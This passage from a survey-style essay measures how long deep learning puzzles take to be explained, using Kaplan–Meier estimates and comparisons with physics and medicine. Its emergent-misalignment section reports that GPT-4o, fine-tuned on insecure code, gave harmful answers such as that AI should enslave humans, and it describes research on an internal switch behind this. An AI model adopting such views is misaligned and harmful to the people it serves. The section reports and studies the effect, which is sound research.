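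Further evidence is mixed. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found power laws in networks trained on random walks on graphs, even though this data has no explicit power-law structure. Enoch and Dohmatob's *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) derived power laws from the uneven frequencies of words, in a model that predicts each token from the previous one. According to *High-Dimensional Statistics*, none of the rigorous analyses covers transformers or attention. Simon and colleagues count Cagnetta's work as progress but conclude that no framework can robustly predict the exponents in advance across realistic settings.

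The first broad report of scaling laws appeared in December 2017, and the phenomenon was recognized in January 2020. Sharma and Kaplan proposed a candidate explanation in April 2020, and theorists had solved simplified models by February 2021, three years after the first report and one year after recognition. Cagnetta's February 2026 result is a tested explanation of one exponent in small transformers. As of October 2026, no tested explanation covers realistic settings in general, so the case is censored at nearly nine years from the first report and nearly seven from recognition.

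### Neural collapse

Engineers often keep training a classifier after it labels every training image correctly, because the loss can still fall. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) examined what happens to the last layer in this period by training 480 networks, using three architectures and seven image datasets.

The layers before the last one turn each image into a list of numbers, or a point in a high-dimensional space. As training continued, the points for the training images in each class converged until they almost coincided. The centres of the classes also became equally far from their common average and from one another. Three such centres form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron. The last layer's weights for each class came to point towards that class's centre, so the network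 in effect assigned each image to the nearest centre.

The angles follow from the symmetry. When we measure the C centres from their average and scale them to length 1, they sum to zero. The squared length of the sum, C + C(C − 1) × cosine, is then also zero, so the cosine of the angle between any two centres is −1/(C − 1). For ten classes this is −0.11, an angle of about 96 degrees.

Three months later, Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020), in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, reproduced the pattern in a much simpler system. They dropped every layer except the last and let the training algorithm move each image's point freely. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) completed the explanation by adding weight decay and the usual classification loss. The loss falls as the network separates the classes, while weight decay penalizes large weights and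 points far from the origin. The paper proved that only the symmetric arrangement minimizes the sum of the loss and these penalties. At every other arrangement where the gradient is zero, this sum curves downward in some direction, so training can escape.

Researchers also used the simplified model to make predictions about full networks. In January 2021, Cong Fang and colleagues used a closely related model to predict that, if some classes have far too few examples, the last layer's weights for those classes will merge. They then observed this in trained networks. *A Geometric Analysis* fixed a network's last layer in the symmetric arrangement from the start and found that the network classified new images about as well as when that layer was trained.

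However, this approach leaves out most of the network. *Extended Unconstrained Features Model for Exploring Deep Neural Collapse* (2022) explains that it treats the points as free variables, whereas a real network has to compute them from images. Because the model contains no images, it would predict the same collapse for random labels, which no network can generalize from. Papyan and colleagues had suggested that collapse improves generalization, but *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that the points for test images do not collapse in the same way. As with the plateau at the edge of stability, theorists could explain the pattern quickly because they did not have to describe the data.

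Neural collapse was first reported and recognized in the same August 2020 paper. A partial model explanation came three months later, a successful test after five months, and a fuller model explanation after nine. The explanation of the last layer's geometry is arguably settled, since Simon and colleagues presented it in 2026 without a competing explanation.

### Lottery tickets

In 2018, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin trained small image classifiers, deleted the smallest weights, and reset the rest to their starting values. The remaining subnetworks, known as lottery tickets, could train to the full network's accuracy with 10 to 20% of its weights. They did worse when started from new random values, so the original starting values mattered. Frankle and Carbin conjectured that training mainly finds and improves a subnetwork that happened to start well.

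Jeffares and van der Schaar judge that later work strongly supports the existence of such subnetworks. Eran Malach and colleagues proved in 2020 that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that, without training, closely approximates any given smaller network. The proof explains why good subnetworks exist, but not why those that Frankle and Carbin found train so well.

The original procedure often failed in larger networks. Frankle and colleagues made it work by resetting the weights to their values from early in training, instead of their initial values. Copies of the network that started from these later weights and were trained on differently ordered data ended in the same low-loss region. This gives a condition under which the procedure works but doesn't explain why it works. Utku Evci and colleagues then found that tickets tend to relearn the solution of the pruned network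 they came from, which suggests that a ticket succeeds partly because it carries information from the first training run, and not only because of lucky initial weights.

Jeffares and van der Schaar report that the search for tickets is sensitive to training settings, that methods for finding them before training have made limited progress, and that it is unclear how much time sparse networks would save on modern hardware. Researchers have less reason to complete the explanation now that little practical benefit is left and Frankle himself advises against further work.

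"The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" first reported winning tickets, small subnetworks that train well on their own, in March 2018, and a candidate explanation dates from the same month. The paper gained recognition in 2019, when it won an award at a major conference. In February 2020, about two years after the first report, Malach's proof gave a model explanation of why the tickets exist. Nobody has a tested explanation of why they train well, more than eight years after the first report and seven after recognition.

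### Emergent abilities

Loss falls smoothly as language models grow, but scores on some tasks seem to jump. In 2020, Brown and colleagues noted a large jump in arithmetic performance between the 13-billion and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3. Jason Wei and colleagues collected many such cases in 2022. They defined an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack, so that extrapolating from the smaller models could not predict it.

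Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) argued that many jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. A test that gives credit only for a perfect answer then has an expected score of p^10.

| Accuracy per token | Accuracy on the whole answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
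| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

The left column rises steadily, while the right one stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit on arithmetic, scores improved smoothly instead of jumping. More than 92% of the emergent abilities they examined in a large collection of tasks appeared under just two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit. They also produced artificial jumps in image networks by choosing a strict metric.

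Critics reply that the strict metric is often the right one, since a sum with one wrong digit is useless. This is fair, but it doesn't require a sudden change inside the model. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) raised a stronger objection when they found that, on some tasks, their models stayed at chance until the training loss fell below a certain value, even under metrics with partial credit. Induction heads also form abruptly, although this happens during training, not between models of different sizes. The formula p^10 also doesn't explain how p, the accuracy per token, improves.

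Sudden jumps in language models' abilities with scale were first reported in May 2020 and recognized as a phenomenon in June 2022. Schaeffer's paper of April 2023 gave a tested explanation for many of the jumps, three years after the first report and ten months after recognition. The explanation removes part of the puzzle, because those jumps need no special mechanism. As of October 2026, more than six years after the first report and four after recognition, researchers have not settled which of the other jumps are real.

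### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues reported in February 2025 that training a language model on a narrow task can make it behave badly in general. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning that they trained it further, on 6,000 examples of an assistant supplying code with security flaws and not mentioning them. On a set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time. The original model gave almost none. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so the flawed code alone was not the cause.

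A leading explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on harmful answers strengthens a malicious one. In June 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found supporting evidence in a pattern of internal activity that was strongest on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern made an ordinary model give harmful answers, and suppressing it made misaligned models behave better. The same month, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues extracted a similar pattern from a smaller model trained on bad medical advice. Removing that pattern also reduced misalignment in models trained on other harmful data.

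These experiments identify an internal switch, but they don't explain why fine-tuning turns it on when bad code or bad medical advice alone would fit the training data. Soligo and Turner's team later produced a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, but they had to penalize changes in its other behaviour. General misalignment fitted the training data better with a smaller change to the weights. This resembles the circuit-efficiency explanation of grokking, but it does not show why general misalignment needs a smaller change. The reason presumably lies in the original training text, which is much harder to vary in an experiment.

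Betley's paper was the first to report the phenomenon and also marked its recognition. Four months later, researchers had a tested explanation of the internal switch, but 20 months after the first report, they still have no settled explanation of why narrow training activates it.

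## Measuring the lags

Theorists had a tested explanation of neural collapse within five months, but they still lack one for flat minima after 29 years. A single figure for how long explanations take has to combine cases this different, and many of the phenomena are still unexplained.

The table gives the date of each stage for fifteen phenomena. "Open" means nobody has reached the stage, and the number after it is the number of years from the first report to December 2026. "Part" marks a test that covers only part of the phenomenon. A range means the date depends on how one reads the evidence.

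| Phenomenon | First report | Recognition | Candidate | Model | Tested | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overparameterized networks generalize | by 1995 | Nov 2016 | 1998 | 2017 | open, 31 | open, 31 |
| Flat minima | 1995–1997 | Sep 2016 | 1995–1997 | 2023 | open, 29–31 | open, 29–31 |
| Adam's advantage | Dec 2014 | Dec 2019 | Dec 2019 | Feb 2024 | open, 12 | open, 12 |
| Warmup | 2017 | 2019 | 2019 | 2020 | 2020–2024 | open, 9 |
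| Batch normalization | Feb 2015 | Dec 2017 | Feb 2015, later refuted | Jun 2017 | open, 12 | open, 12 |
| Double descent | 1989 | Dec 2018 | by 1990 | 1990 | Dec 2019 (part) | open, 37 |
| Edge of stability (plateau) | 2018 | Mar 2021 | Mar 2021 | May 2022 | Sep 2022 | 2026 |
| Progressive sharpening | Jul 2018 | Mar 2021 | by 2022 | 2022 | open, 8 | open, 8 |
| In-context learning | Feb 2019 | May 2020 | Nov 2021 | Dec 2021–May 2024 | Mar 2022 (part) | open, 8 |
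| Grokking (the delay) | 2021 | Jan 2022 | May 2022 | Oct 2022 | Sep 2023 (part) | open, 5 |
| Scaling laws | Dec 2017 | Jan 2020 | Apr 2020 | Feb 2021 | open, 9 | open, 9 |
| Neural collapse | Aug 2020 | Aug 2020 | Nov 2020 | Nov 2020–May 2021 | Jan 2021 | 2026 |
| Lottery tickets | Mar 2018 | 2019 | Mar 2018 | Feb 2020 | open, 9 | open, 9 |
| Emergent abilities | May 2020 | Jun 2022 | Apr 2023 | Apr 2023 | Apr 2023 (part) | open, 7 |
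| Emergent misalignment | Feb 2025 | Feb 2025 | Jun 2025 | open, 2 | Jun 2025 (part) | open, 2 |

Another grader could classify several of these entries differently. Batch normalization has had tested explanations of individual effects since 2017, but no tested explanation covers its benefits as a whole. Only the plateau and neural collapse count as settled, and both classifications are arguable. The explanation of the plateau, for example, covers only full-batch training.

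Five of the seven phenomena without a tested explanation also fall under the ten open directions that Simon and colleagues list independently. The other two are batch normalization and lottery tickets.

### Why an average misleads

For the eight phenomena with a tested explanation, the average lag from recognition is 1.6 years. This average excludes the seven censored cases, which have so far gone an average of 8.1 years without a tested explanation.

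Recent phenomena add a second distortion, because a puzzle from 2025 can't yet have a measured lag of more than two years. If half of all puzzles took one year to explain and the other half took 20, every puzzle from 2000 would have been explained by 2026, with an average lag of 10.5 years. Only the quick half of the puzzles from 2020 would have been explained, so their average lag would be one year. Explanation would seem to have become about ten times faster although nothing had changed.

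### The Kaplan–Meier estimate

Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. Their usual solution is a formula that Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. Applied to puzzles, it is

share still unexplained at age t = product of (1 − explanations / cases at risk)

with one factor for each age up to t at which an explanation arrived. A case is at risk at a given age if it has reached that age without an explanation. An open case therefore counts for as long as it has lasted and then drops out.

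The next table applies the formula to model explanations, with ages counted from the first report. Where only the year of an event is known, the calculation uses the middle of that year. For the ranges, it uses 1997 for flat minima, 2024 for the test of warmup, May 2021 for the model of neural collapse, and, for in-context learning, December 2021, when researchers described what the network computes.

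| Age in years | Event | At risk | Share without a model explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Neural collapse | 15 | 93% |
| 1.0 | Double descent | 14 | 87% |
| 1.3 | Grokking | 13 | 80% |
| 1.8 | Emergent misalignment drops out, still open | 12 | 80% |
| 1.9 | Lottery tickets | 11 | 73% |
| 2.3 | Batch normalization | 10 | 65% |
| 2.8 | In-context learning | 9 | 58% |
| 2.9 | Emergent abilities | 8 | 51% |
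| 3.0 | Warmup | 7 | 44% |
| 3.2 | Scaling laws | 6 | 36% |
| 3.9 | Edge of stability | 5 | 29% |
| 4.0 | Progressive sharpening | 4 | 22% |
| 9.2 | Adam's advantage | 3 | 15% |
| 22.0 | Overparameterized networks | 2 | 7% |
| 26.0 | Flat minima | 1 | 0% |

The first factor is 1 − 1/15, or 93%. When the model explanation for lottery tickets appeared, 11 cases were still at risk, so the share fell from 80% to 80% × (1 − 1/11), or 73%. The share first drops below half at 3.0 years, which is the median.

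Tested explanations give a very different result.

| Age in years | Event | At risk | Share without a tested explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Emergent misalignment | 15 | 93% |
| 0.4 | Neural collapse | 14 | 87% |
| 2.2 | Grokking | 13 | 80% |
| 2.9 | Emergent abilities | 12 | 73% |
| 3.1 | In-context learning | 11 | 67% |
| 4.2 | Edge of stability | 10 | 60% |
| 7.0 | Warmup | 9 | 53% |
| 8.4 to 29.5 | Six cases drop out, still open | 8 | 53% |
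| 30.5 | Double descent | 2 | 27% |
| 31.5 | Overparameterized networks drop out, still open | 1 | 27% |

The share of phenomena still unexplained stays at 53% for more than 20 years and then halves when double descent is explained, so the median lag is formally 30.5 years. But this figure depends on double descent alone, and only one other phenomenon has reached that age. It also depends on a search of old journals by Loog and colleagues, which found a report of double descent earlier than the 2018 preprint by Belkin and colleagues. If the lag were counted from that preprint, it would be one year, and the median would be 7.0 years.

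The method also assumes that puzzles have the same prospects regardless of when they were discovered. Progressive sharpening drops out of the calculation at 8.4 years, and beyond that age the estimate depends increasingly on puzzles from the 1980s and 1990s. Computers were slow and researchers were few when those puzzles were new, so those puzzles are a poor guide to how soon one from 2018 will be explained.

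### How the choices move the answer

The next table shows the median lags in years, calculated from both starting dates and under other ways of grading. Double descent and batch normalization had model explanations before the field recognized them as puzzles, so their lags from recognition count as zero.

| Grading | Model, from first report | Model, from recognition | Tested, from first report | Tested, from recognition |
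|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 3.0 | 1.0 | 30.5 | 5.0 |
| In-context learning as three questions | 3.2 | 1.1 | 30.5 | not reached |
| The first test of any part counts | 3.0 | 1.0 | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Only tests of the whole phenomenon count | 3.0 | 1.0 | not reached | not reached |

The third row uses the date of the earliest successful test of any part, which is June 2017 for batch normalization, 2020 for warmup and January 2023 for grokking. The last row includes only the tests for neural collapse, warmup and the plateau at the edge of stability.

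The median for model explanations stays between 1.0 and 3.2 years under every grading in the table. These lags are short partly because theorists can keep simplifying a system until they can solve it. For example, the proof about lottery tickets shows that good subnetworks exist, which is easier than showing why they train well. A short lag to a model explanation is therefore weak evidence that a puzzle was easy.

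The median time to a tested explanation could be 1.5 years, 30.5 years or not yet reached. Even the median of 5.0 years from recognition depends on the judgement that the 2024 work on warmup counts as a test. Without it, the share of phenomena lacking a tested explanation would not fall below half, so there would be no median.

Under the original grading, seven of the eight tested explanations came within two years of the puzzle being recognized, and the eighth took five years. The rate of tested explanations was about 0.30 per open puzzle per year in the first two years (7 explanations in 23.6 puzzle-years) and about 0.02 after that (1 in 45.5).

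This could mean that researchers lose interest in puzzles they don't solve quickly. But it would also happen if some puzzles were easier than others, since the easy ones would be explained first. Lenient grading may contribute too, because five of the seven quick explanations cover only part of their phenomenon.

### What studies of conjectures measured

Mathematicians' conjectures have often been used for this kind of measurement because each has a clear beginning and end. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, began with an estimate published in *New Scientist* in 2010, which was based on 18 solved problems and put the chance of a solution to P versus NP by 2024 at about 50%. (P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check.) Readers objected that the estimate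 left out all the unsolved problems.

Hisano and Sornette studied 144 conjectures from a Wikipedia list, 60 of which mathematicians had resolved. The data fitted reasonably well with each open conjecture having a constant chance of about 1% per year of being resolved, which implies an average wait of 100 years. They estimated a 41% chance that P versus NP would be solved by the end of 2024. It wasn't, but that is only weak evidence against their estimate.

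They also found that the number of new conjectures had grown by about 2% a year, roughly as fast as the world's population. Most conjectures on the list were therefore too recent to have been open for long. Similarly, twelve of the fifteen deep learning phenomena date from December 2014 or later, so their lags can't be longer than 12 years.

*Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, 2020) was written for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. Bergal applied the Kaplan–Meier formula to conjectures that also came from Wikipedia and estimated a half-life of 117 years, the time it takes for half of the conjectures to be resolved. A constant rate of 0.01 per year would give a half-life of 69 years, so two careful studies with similar sources differ by a factor of 1.7.

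Both studies are right to include open cases and to search for the date when somebody first stated each problem. But their numbers don't apply directly to deep learning, because a proof settles a conjecture, whereas an explanation can be partly right, and a theorist can get credit for explaining a simpler version of the puzzle. Bergal suggests using the conjectures as a starting estimate for theoretical problems in AI only to the extent that those problems resemble conjectures. A question such as why sharpness rises is more like a problem in natural science.

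### Which puzzles get onto the list

Both studies of conjectures warn that their lists contain only problems people remember. Bergal points out that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, and that especially hard problems may become more famous. Hisano and Sornette found signs that their list was missing many conjectures that took a few years to a few decades to solve, probably because these were never famous enough.

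The record of puzzling deep learning phenomena is missing cases at both extremes. If an engineer notices an odd curve and explains it immediately, nobody names it, and its lag of zero isn't counted. An unexplained curve is also left out if nobody else notices it. A list like this one made in 2010 would probably have omitted double descent, which was then 21 years old and known to a few specialists as peaking. Losing the quick cases makes the typical lag look too long, while losing the forgotten ones makes it look too short, and there is no way to tell which effect is larger.

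Researchers also prefer puzzles that are easy to isolate. Jeffares and van der Schaar take their definition of a deep learning phenomenon from a 2019 workshop, which asked for unusual behaviour that researchers could isolate and analyse. They add that such work doesn't require a new method that beats a benchmark, so researchers can ask questions where any answer is interesting. Choosing puzzles this way is reasonable, but it favours the ones that are easiest to explain.

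The list of fifteen also leaves out some phenomena. Simon and colleagues describe one in which the first-layer weights of trained networks line up with the input directions to which the output is most sensitive. Researchers reported it in 2024 and have only partly explained it. Another is that networks with different designs and training data tend to develop similar internal representations, though how similar depends on the measure. If both were added as open cases, the median lag to a tested explanation would stay at 30.5 years when counted from the first report, but would no longer be reached when counted from recognition.

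### Years and effort

Researchers focus heavily on a few puzzles. Jeffares and van der Schaar searched the main papers at three large conferences in 2024 for the exact phrases "double descent", "grokking" and "lottery ticket".

| Conference, 2024 | Papers with at least one of the phrases |
|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 149 |
| ICML | 132 |
| ICLR | 108 |

That makes 389 papers in one year. The three founding papers were also gaining thousands of citations a year. The counts overstate how many people work on these puzzles, because one passing mention is enough for a paper to count. They also exclude the other twelve phenomena, so we can't use them to measure how much less attention those get.

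A lag in years can be a poor measure of difficulty because it doesn't account for how many research groups worked on the puzzle. If difficulty is measured in group-years, a puzzle that 100 groups explain in two years (200 group-years) is ten times harder than one that a single group explains in 20 years (20 group-years).

Double descent's long lag may reflect a lack of effort, since hardly anyone worked on it for most of the 30 years before the tests on deep networks. Many teams worked on grokking from the start, and its lag was short. But attention does not guarantee success, since lottery tickets have been widely studied and still lack a tested explanation of why they train well.

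Nobody has measured the effort spent on each puzzle. Yearly paper counts would be a start, but someone would have to separate papers that try to explain a phenomenon from those that only mention it.

### What fifteen cases can show

Five years after recognition, 47% of the fifteen phenomena still had no tested explanation. The fifteen are not a random sample, and some of them are related. The plateau and progressive sharpening gained recognition through the same paper, and the same small group of theorists worked on several of the others. Even if the fifteen were a random sample of independent cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 70%.

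The grades depend on one reading of the literature, which adds uncertainty that this range does not include. Hisano and Sornette had almost ten times as many cases, with far clearer end dates, and still could not tell which of four mathematical curves best described the waiting times. The fifteen cases here show that a model explanation usually comes years before a tested one, but they are far too few to estimate the typical lag to a tested explanation.

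## How long explanations took in physics and biology

Physics, biology and medicine have much longer records of puzzles and their explanations than deep learning does. The table lists eleven well-known cases and dates each explanation by the work usually credited with it. In most cases, that work comes closest to stage 3, a tested explanation.

| Phenomenon | First report | Explanation | Lag in years | What had to come first |
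|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citrus fruit cures scurvy | 1747 | 1932 | 185 | The idea of a vitamin, and an animal that gets scurvy |
| Tiny grains in water never stop jiggling (Brownian motion) | 1827 | 1905 | 78 | A statistical theory of heat |
| Ether makes patients unconscious | 1846 | open | 180 so far | Not yet known |
| Mercury's orbit turns faster than Newton's theory predicts | 1859 | 1915 | 56 | A new theory of gravity |
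| Traits of pea plants appear in fixed ratios | 1866 | 1903 | 37 | Observations of chromosomes in dividing cells |
| The wavelengths of hydrogen's light fit a simple formula | 1885 | 1913 | 28 | The energy quantum and the atomic nucleus |
| Aspirin relieves pain | 1897 | 1971 | 74 | The discovery of prostaglandins |
| Some cold metals lose all electrical resistance | 1911 | 1957 | 46 | Quantum mechanics |
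| Too few neutrinos arrive from the Sun | 1968 | 2001 | 33 | A new kind of detector |
| Some ceramics superconduct at much higher temperatures | 1986 | open | 40 so far | Not yet known |
| The Hall resistance has steps at fractions | 1982 | 1983 | 1 | Nothing new |

The median lag, by the Kaplan–Meier formula, is 56 years. As with deep learning, the lags depend on the choice of dates. Gregor Mendel published his ratios in 1866, but hardly anyone noticed until botanists rediscovered them in 1900. By 1903 Walter Sutton and Theodor Boveri had traced them to chromosomes, which come in pairs that separate when egg and pollen cells form. The lag was 37 years if counted from Mendel's publication, or three if counted from the rediscovery. It is longer if the explanation must include what genes are made of, which biologists didn't work out until the 1940s and 1950s.

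### Waiting for an idea or an instrument

The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves slowly around the Sun. The pull of the other planets accounts for more than 500 arcseconds of this movement per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). In 1859 Urbain Le Verrier found another 38 arcseconds per century that their pull didn't explain, and in 1882 Simon Newcomb raised the figure to about 43, according to *Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity*. Le Verrier had correctly predicted Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, so astronomers searched for a planet inside Mercury's orbit, but they found none. Newcomb suggested changing Newton's law of gravity slightly, but the change conflicted with the Moon's orbit.

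*Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (Janssen and Renn, 2021) describes how Einstein explained the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. In 1913 he and his friend Michele Besso tested a draft of general relativity on it. They first got 1,821 arcseconds because they had made the Sun ten times too heavy. The corrected result was 18, less than half of what they needed, but Einstein told nobody and kept working on the draft theory. In November 1915 the finished theory gave the required 43. The anomaly was already known, but the match was still convincing because the theory had no number he could have adjusted to fit it.

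The pattern in hydrogen's visible wavelengths took 28 years to explain, mostly because the explanation depended on later discoveries elsewhere in physics. In 1885 Johann Balmer found that the wavelengths fit the formula 364.5 × n²/(n² − 4) nanometres. For example, n = 3 gives 656, the red line, and n = 4 gives 486, the blue-green one. Niels Bohr derived the formula in 1913, including the number 364.5, from the charge and mass of the electron and other known constants. He needed Max Planck's energy quantum, introduced in 1900, and Ernest Rutherford's atomic nucleus, proposed in 1911, only two years before Bohr's derivation.

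Experimenters studying Brownian motion had also been measuring the wrong quantity. They tried to measure the grains' speed, but a grain changes direction too often for anyone to observe its true speed. Einstein showed in 1905 that they should measure a grain's distance from its starting point, which typically grows with the square root of time. He predicted that a grain one-thousandth of a millimetre wide would typically move about six times its width in a minute, and so only twice as far in four minutes. Jean Perrin confirmed the theory within about four years.

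The Sun's nuclear reactions emit particles called neutrinos, and in 1968 Raymond Davis's first results showed far fewer of them than expected. A year later, Vladimir Gribov and Bruno Pontecorvo suggested that many neutrinos change on the way to Earth into a type that Davis's detector couldn't register. Physicists could not test this properly until 2001, when a Canadian detector sensitive to the other types began reporting results.

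### Superconductivity, a slow case

In April 1911 Heike Kamerlingh Onnes cooled mercury with liquid helium and found that its electrical resistance vanished. *Failed theories of superconductivity* (Schmalian, 2010) describes how Einstein, Bohr, Heisenberg, Feynman and others failed to explain this.

Early attempts to explain superconductivity could not have succeeded, because it is a quantum effect and physicists did not formulate quantum mechanics until 1925 and 1926. In 1922 Einstein proposed that the current runs along closed chains of molecules. If he was right, chains in one metal would not connect to those in another, so current should not be able to cross between two different superconductors. Kamerlingh Onnes tested this with lead and tin, and the current crossed. Few others could have done the experiment, since until 1923 his laboratory in Leiden was the only one with liquid helium.

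Quantum mechanics soon explained magnetism and ordinary conduction, but not superconductivity. Felix Bloch proved that electrons in their lowest-energy state can't carry a net current, which ruled out his own theory. Many theorists also mistakenly treated a superconductor as simply a perfect conductor, which would trap any magnetic field that was inside it when it was cooled. In 1933 Walter Meissner and Robert Ochsenfeld found that a superconductor pushes the field out instead. Fritz and Heinz London soon wrote equations for this behaviour, but could not derive them from the motion of electrons. Heisenberg still treated perfect conduction as the basic fact in the late 1940s, and his theory failed.

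The next important clue came in 1950, when two laboratories found that the temperature at which a metal becomes superconducting depends on the mass of its atoms. In mercury, atoms 2% heavier lowered this temperature by about 1%. Atomic vibrations therefore had to be involved in superconductivity. John Bardeen and Herbert Fröhlich independently worked out that these vibrations make electrons weakly attract one another.

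Feynman thought this was the right starting point but could not derive superconductivity from it. He used perturbation theory, which begins with electrons that don't attract one another and adds corrections in powers of g, the strength of the attraction. In the theory that Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer published in 1957, the critical temperature is proportional to e^(−1/g). This factor is 0.0067 when g is 0.2 and 0.000045 when g is 0.1. As g approaches zero, the factor shrinks faster than any power of g, so no number of corrections adds up to it.

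The 1957 theory explained nearly everything known about superconductors, and experimenters soon confirmed its new predictions (*Remarks on the first hundred years of superconductivity*, 2011). It came 46 years after the discovery of superconductivity, 31 after quantum mechanics, 24 after Meissner's experiment and seven after the discovery about atomic mass. But the ceramic superconductors discovered in 1986 work at temperatures above what the theory can easily explain (*myPhysmatics*, 2025). They still lack an accepted explanation, although physicists have known the underlying equations all along.

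### The fractional quantum Hall effect, a fast case

When a current flows through a thin layer in a magnetic field, the field pushes electrons to one side and creates a sideways voltage. The Hall resistance is this voltage divided by the current. In 1980 Klaus von Klitzing found that the Hall resistance of a very cold, flat layer of electrons rises in steps as the field gets stronger. The steps occur at h/(νe²), where h is Planck's constant, e is the electron's charge and ν is a whole number. The highest step, with ν = 1, is at about 25,800 ohms. Physicists could explain all of these steps by treating each electron separately.

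Daniel Tsui and Horst Störmer then found a step three times as high, at ν = 1/3, which electrons acting separately couldn't produce. They first observed it on 7 October 1981, according to a speaker in MIT's recorded symposium *Horst Störmer, Dan Tsui & Bob Laughlin* (1999), and published it in 1982. Robert Laughlin explained it within a year of the discovery, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (1998).

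Laughlin proposed that the electrons form a liquid in which they keep apart. His formula for the liquid contains the factor (z₁ − z₂)^m for each pair of electrons at positions z₁ and z₂. The factor is zero when the positions coincide, so no two electrons are ever found in the same place. Quantum mechanics requires the formula to change sign when two electrons trade places, which happens only if m is odd. With m = 3, the formula gives the step at 1/3 and implies that disturbances in the liquid carry one-third of an electron's charge.

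Physics Today's *Physics Nobel Prize Goes to Tsui, Stormer and Laughlin* (1998) shows how much of the groundwork for explaining the fractional quantum Hall effect already existed. Laughlin had already explained why von Klitzing's steps were so precise, and other theorists had studied fractional charges. His first attempt was wrong, but a referee pointed out why, and plasma physicists at his laboratory then showed him solved problems with similar mathematics. Arthur Gossard had also grown an unusually clean crystal, in which electrons moved about ten times as freely as in silicon. Störmer said that with it "anyone could have done the experiment". The one-year lag between discovery and explanation excludes the decade of work on growing such crystals.

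The lag also makes the explanation look more complete than it was. Experimenters didn't measure the one-third charge directly until 1997. In October 1998 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences said that Laughlin's liquid could explain all the steps found so far. Two months later Physics Today quoted Störmer as saying one of them, discovered in 1987, was still a puzzle.

Superconductivity and the fractional quantum Hall effect both involve large numbers of electrons acting together near absolute zero, and both required equipment that few laboratories had, so cost doesn't account for most of the difference in how quickly they were explained. When Laughlin began working on the fractional quantum Hall effect, he already had quantum mechanics, a precise measurement of the right quantity and a system with few impurities. After superconductivity was discovered, physicists had to wait 15 years for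 quantum mechanics and 22 years for the measurement they needed.

### Remedies and engines

Medicine has closer parallels to warmup and batch normalization, because doctors also use treatments before anyone knows why they work. Bayer's chemists made pure aspirin in 1897. In 1971 John Vane showed that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, which promote pain and fever. Nobody could have discovered this in 1897, because physiologists didn't identify prostaglandins until the 1930s.

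People can lose a remedy when they don't know why it works. In 1747 James Lind tested six treatments on sailors with scurvy, and those who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest. Many doctors thought the acid in the fruit was the cure. In the 1860s the British navy changed from lemons to limes, which are just as sour but contain much less vitamin C, and scurvy later returned on some voyages. Chemists identified vitamin C as the cure in 1932.

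General anaesthesia shows how a strong correlation can point to the wrong cause. Around 1900 Hans Meyer and Ernest Overton found that anaesthetics are more potent the better they dissolve in oil, a rule that held over a huge range of potencies. This suggested that they act on the fatty membranes of nerve cells. But in 1984 Nicholas Franks and William Lieb showed that anaesthetics also block a protein when no fat is present, and most researchers now study their effects on proteins. Researchers have found many of the proteins that anaesthetics act on but still debate how these effects make a person unconscious.

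Steam engines are the usual example of a technology that preceded its theory, and Simon and colleagues use it together with aeroplanes. Thomas Newcomen built a working engine in 1712, Sadi Carnot published the first theory of engine efficiency in 1824, and Rudolf Clausius put thermodynamics into roughly its modern form in 1850. The theory limits the share of heat that an engine can turn into work to

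1 − (temperature of the cold side / temperature of the hot side)

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 373 degrees and a condenser at 303, the limit is 19%. Newcomen's engine achieved about 1%, so engineers could improve on it for a century by trial and error. Thermodynamics went on to explain far more than engines, so a late theory can still be worth having. But a lag of 112 to 138 years is not much comfort to anyone who wants a theory of deep learning soon.

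### What physicists knew about the Sun

In a debate about whether partial theories are useful, in the comments under *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, Dmitry Vaintrob imagines people who want to know whether the Sun will destroy the Earth but have only the physics from before the Second World War. They understand the hydrogen atom and a few idealized cases, none of which explains the Sun. Physicists who kept developing such methods came to understand the Sun and later arrived at the Standard Model, today's theory of elementary particles, though a critic might have said early on that they were on the wrong track.

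The essayist replies that by the 1930s physicists already knew what the Sun was made of, where its energy came from, how the mass and brightness of stars were related, and two possible end states of a star. The essayist thinks that deep learning theory in 2026 has scaling laws, which resemble the relation between mass and brightness, and perhaps rough equivalents of the end states, but almost nothing that corresponds to the Sun's composition or energy source.

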